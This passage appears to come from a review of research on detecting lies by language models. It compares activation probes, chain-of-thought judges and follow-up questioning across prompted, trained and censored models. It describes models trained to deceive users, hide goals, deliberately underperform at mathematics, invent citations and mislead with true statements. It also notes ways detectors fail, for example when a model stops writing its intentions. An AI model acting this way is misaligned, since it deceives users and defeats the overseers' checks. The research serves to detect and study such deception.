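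The meaning of a detection score depends on where the lies came from. Lies that a model is instructed to tell are easy to collect, and a neutral prompt usually shows whether the model knows the right answer. But a detector may succeed on these lies by recognising the instruction to lie. In other tests, researchers write the lies themselves. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may process a lie it reads differently from one it chose to tell.

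A model trained to lie needs no instruction in its prompt, which makes it more like a model that has acquired a hidden goal. But the training may have changed its beliefs or taught it to give false answers automatically, so a probe that finds no lie could be right. Spontaneous lies are closest to what people worry about, but researchers have few clear examples, and each usually has several innocent explanations.

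Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they denied. One model trained to believe that its user was female still assumed the user was a man in 23% of new situations. Many of these models were built on Llama 3.3 70B, which, even before such training, falsely reported having hidden behaviours on 17.5% to 20% of questions about them.

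Factual labels can be wrong too. In a Liars' Bench dataset about hazardous science, a wrong answer counts as a lie if the model answered correctly when the question seemed harmless. Cooney and colleagues ran an automated check that flagged the supposedly correct answer as questionable in 34% of the samples labelled as lies. A poor score on such data may therefore understate how well a detector works.

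No test can avoid the problem entirely. To label a response as a lie, researchers must first establish that the model believes otherwise, which is already a form of lie detection. Their test sets will therefore contain only lies that at least one known method can reveal.

### Thirty-one prompted models and thirteen trained ones

Cooney and colleagues tried to build better tests for both prompted and trained lies. They compared four detectors, of which only the two probes read activations:

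- **Judge:** GPT-5.5 Pro reads the transcript, including the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before its answer.
- **Apollo probe:** This follows the design of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and reads activations from the answer itself.
- **Did-You-Lie probe:** The researchers ask the model whether it lied and read the activations at its "yes" or "no".
- **Unrelated questions:** This version of the detector from Pacchiardi and colleagues uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 follow-up questions.

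The new Did-You-Lie probe was trained on data from models told to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. An honest model and one that denies its lie both answer "no" when asked if they lied, so the probe can't rely on that word alone.

To test prompted lies, the researchers wrote 64 prompts that induce lying and 64 that induce honesty, and combined them with trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They tested 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. They scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged as lies. Guessing gives a score of 0.5.

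All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. The Apollo probe, for example, scored 0.64 on a small Qwen model and 0.95 on three of the stronger models. This eases the worry that lies would be harder to detect in better models, but only for models following an instruction to lie.

To train models to lie, the researchers started with two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. They wrote a prompt describing a hidden behaviour, had the model answer about 2,000 questions with that prompt, and used GPT-5.5 to make small corrections to the answers. They then removed the prompt and trained the model on the corrected answers. They did this with both models for seven behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or deliberately failing at mathematics in English. One combination of model and behaviour did not produce lies consistently enough, which left 13 trained models.

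One of the models believes that its user is a woman. When the user asks for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, the model uses the feminine form of the verb. When the user asks whether it thinks they are male or female, it acknowledges in its chain of thought that it knows, but answers that it has no such information. The researchers kept only lies where the chain of thought clearly showed the hidden belief. They also checked whether the models acted on their beliefs in new situations. The gender models did so in 60% of cases for one Qwen model and 78% for the other.

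The three detectors that do not read the chain of thought did much worse on these models than on prompted lies:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained | AUC, prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

A detector that passes 99% of honest answers needs to catch only 5% of lies to reach a balanced accuracy of 0.52, since (0.99 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.52. The Apollo probe's AUC of 0.75 shows that it still tended to rank lies above honest answers, so part of the problem was the threshold. But a developer who doesn't know which answers are lies would have trouble choosing a better threshold.

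The judge scored 0.82, but it reads the chain of thought, and the researchers had selected lies that were visible there. Its advantage would disappear if a model stopped writing down its intentions. On prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write such reasoning, the judge scored 0.53 and the Apollo probe scored 0.84.

Training was only part of the reason for the drop. Cooney and colleagues also gave an ordinary Qwen model the original prompt about the user's gender, without training it. The Apollo probe still scored 0.50, so it failed on this kind of lie whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training had lowered its score.

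The researchers thought they were far from being able to make high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs. They thought it more plausible that a weak signal could help auditors who also use other methods. Their trained models had not been trained to evade the detectors, so their lies may also have been easier to detect than those of a model that tries to avoid detection.

### Larger probes and a disputed belief

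In *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues reported much better results on most of the same hidden behaviours. They suspected that earlier probes had been too simple and had seen too few kinds of falsehood. They collected 163,016 transcripts, mostly cases where the conversation itself reveals the falsehood, such as an assistant misreporting a search result. Labelling these cases doesn't require a theory of what the model believes. Their most flexible probe is a small neural network that reads six layers at every token of the last exchange, rather than a single direction.

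They tested the probe on seven of the trained models from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own. The AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender models, and 0.63 on the model that fails at mathematics. The probe could also distinguish between two models that denied having the same hidden goal when only one of them had it.

The researchers also asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to admitting and denying a lie. This simple test had a median AUC of 0.91, as good as the probe's, so the probe's scores don't show that it could detect anything the models would not reveal. The researchers also kept only lies that a monitor could spot in the chain of thought, so both methods might have failed on a model that revealed less.

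The low score on the mathematics model led to a disagreement about whether the model believed it had the goal of underperforming. Cooney and colleagues had found that, on 94% of new mathematics questions, such models reasoned about underperforming, and took this as evidence of the belief. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues argued that the model does not necessarily believe it has the goal when someone merely asks about it. When they put an example of the behaviour into the conversation, the AUC rose to 0.93.

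Both could be right if the belief is active only while the model does mathematics. But if researchers conclude that a model had no belief whenever a probe fails to find one, no failure could ever count against the probe. The added example helps because it tests the explanation separately.

The team's own model promotes a fictional cloud company to business customers and behaves normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of its denials to business customers with 2% false alarms, but only 2% of its denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the version free users meet may "believe" it has no hidden goal. If so, its denials would be sincere, and an auditor who talks only to that version would find no deception.

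### Falsehoods nobody trained for the experiment

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied two Qwen3 models whose Chinese developers had trained them to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often make false claims about these subjects, and nobody designed those falsehoods to test a detector.

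The models sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they have learned the facts. The evidence is stronger for one of them, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Over ten attempts at each question, its answers included 26% of the facts the researchers were looking for. After training on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, its answers included 73%. The new training contained none of those facts, so the model must have learned them earlier.

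Casademunt and colleagues trained linear probes on 306 pairs of true statements that followed an instruction to be either accurate or inaccurate. These probes could also separate false answers about censored subjects from true ones. The researchers also tried showing the model its own answer, as if another model had written it, and asking whether it was accurate. The probes did nearly as well as this method on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking but worse on Qwen3-32B. Asking the model was almost as accurate as using an uncensored model, and the researchers suggested that lie detection "may be a surprisingly easy problem".

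That conclusion is too broad for this evidence. The researchers left out ambiguous answers, and they chose the wording of the training instructions partly by how well the probes did on similar censored questions. A model that readily identifies its own falsehoods when asked is also making little effort to hide them. The results do show that probes trained on artificial examples can work on falsehoods that arose outside the laboratory. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues later got AUCs of at least 0.98 on the same subjects with all but the smallest model they tested, though they too kept only clearly true and clearly false answers.

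Whether these answers are lies depends on the definition. Some researchers count a falsehood as a lie if the model holds the contrary belief in any context. Cooney and colleagues require the model to know, as it answers, that it is lying. A censored model clearly has the relevant knowledge, but it is harder to show that the model uses it while repeating the official version.

### Deception without a false statement

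A perfect lie detector would still miss people who deceive by telling the truth. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) gives the example of Samuel Bronston. When a lawyer asked him in court whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, Bronston replied that his company had once had one in Zurich. This was true, but it falsely implied that he had never had a personal account.

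Berger tested three small models on 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading answer that was not false. For example, when asked what industry the chip company Broadcom works in, a model could reply that Broadcom originally made LEDs. When asked for the misleading answer and shown two examples, Gemma picked it 74 times, Llama 67 times and Mistral only 22 times.

Berger then trained probes on Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements and ran all three kinds of answer through the models. Each probe had two versions, one trained on plain statements and the other on the same statements presented as replies in a short dialogue.

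| Model and training data | Lies flagged | Misleading answers flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, plain statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama, dialogue | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma, plain statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma, dialogue | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral, plain statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral, dialogue | 65% | 82% | 19% |

The probes trained on plain statements missed roughly half of the misleading answers. Training on dialogue helped, and Berger suggests that those probes may have picked up something about deceptiveness as well as truth. But a probe might instead flag some misleading answers because they are odd replies that barely address the question. For example, one reply to a question about the diet of hippos is a remark about what African predators hunt.

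The models were also told to mislead and chose from prepared answers, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would mislead on their own. Berger proposes looking for representations of what the listener believes, since all deception aims to give someone else a false belief. Smith and colleagues suggest a simpler addition to the falsehood detector, questioning the model afterwards and running the detector on its replies. A direct question about personal accounts would have made it much harder for Bronston to mislead the court without lying.
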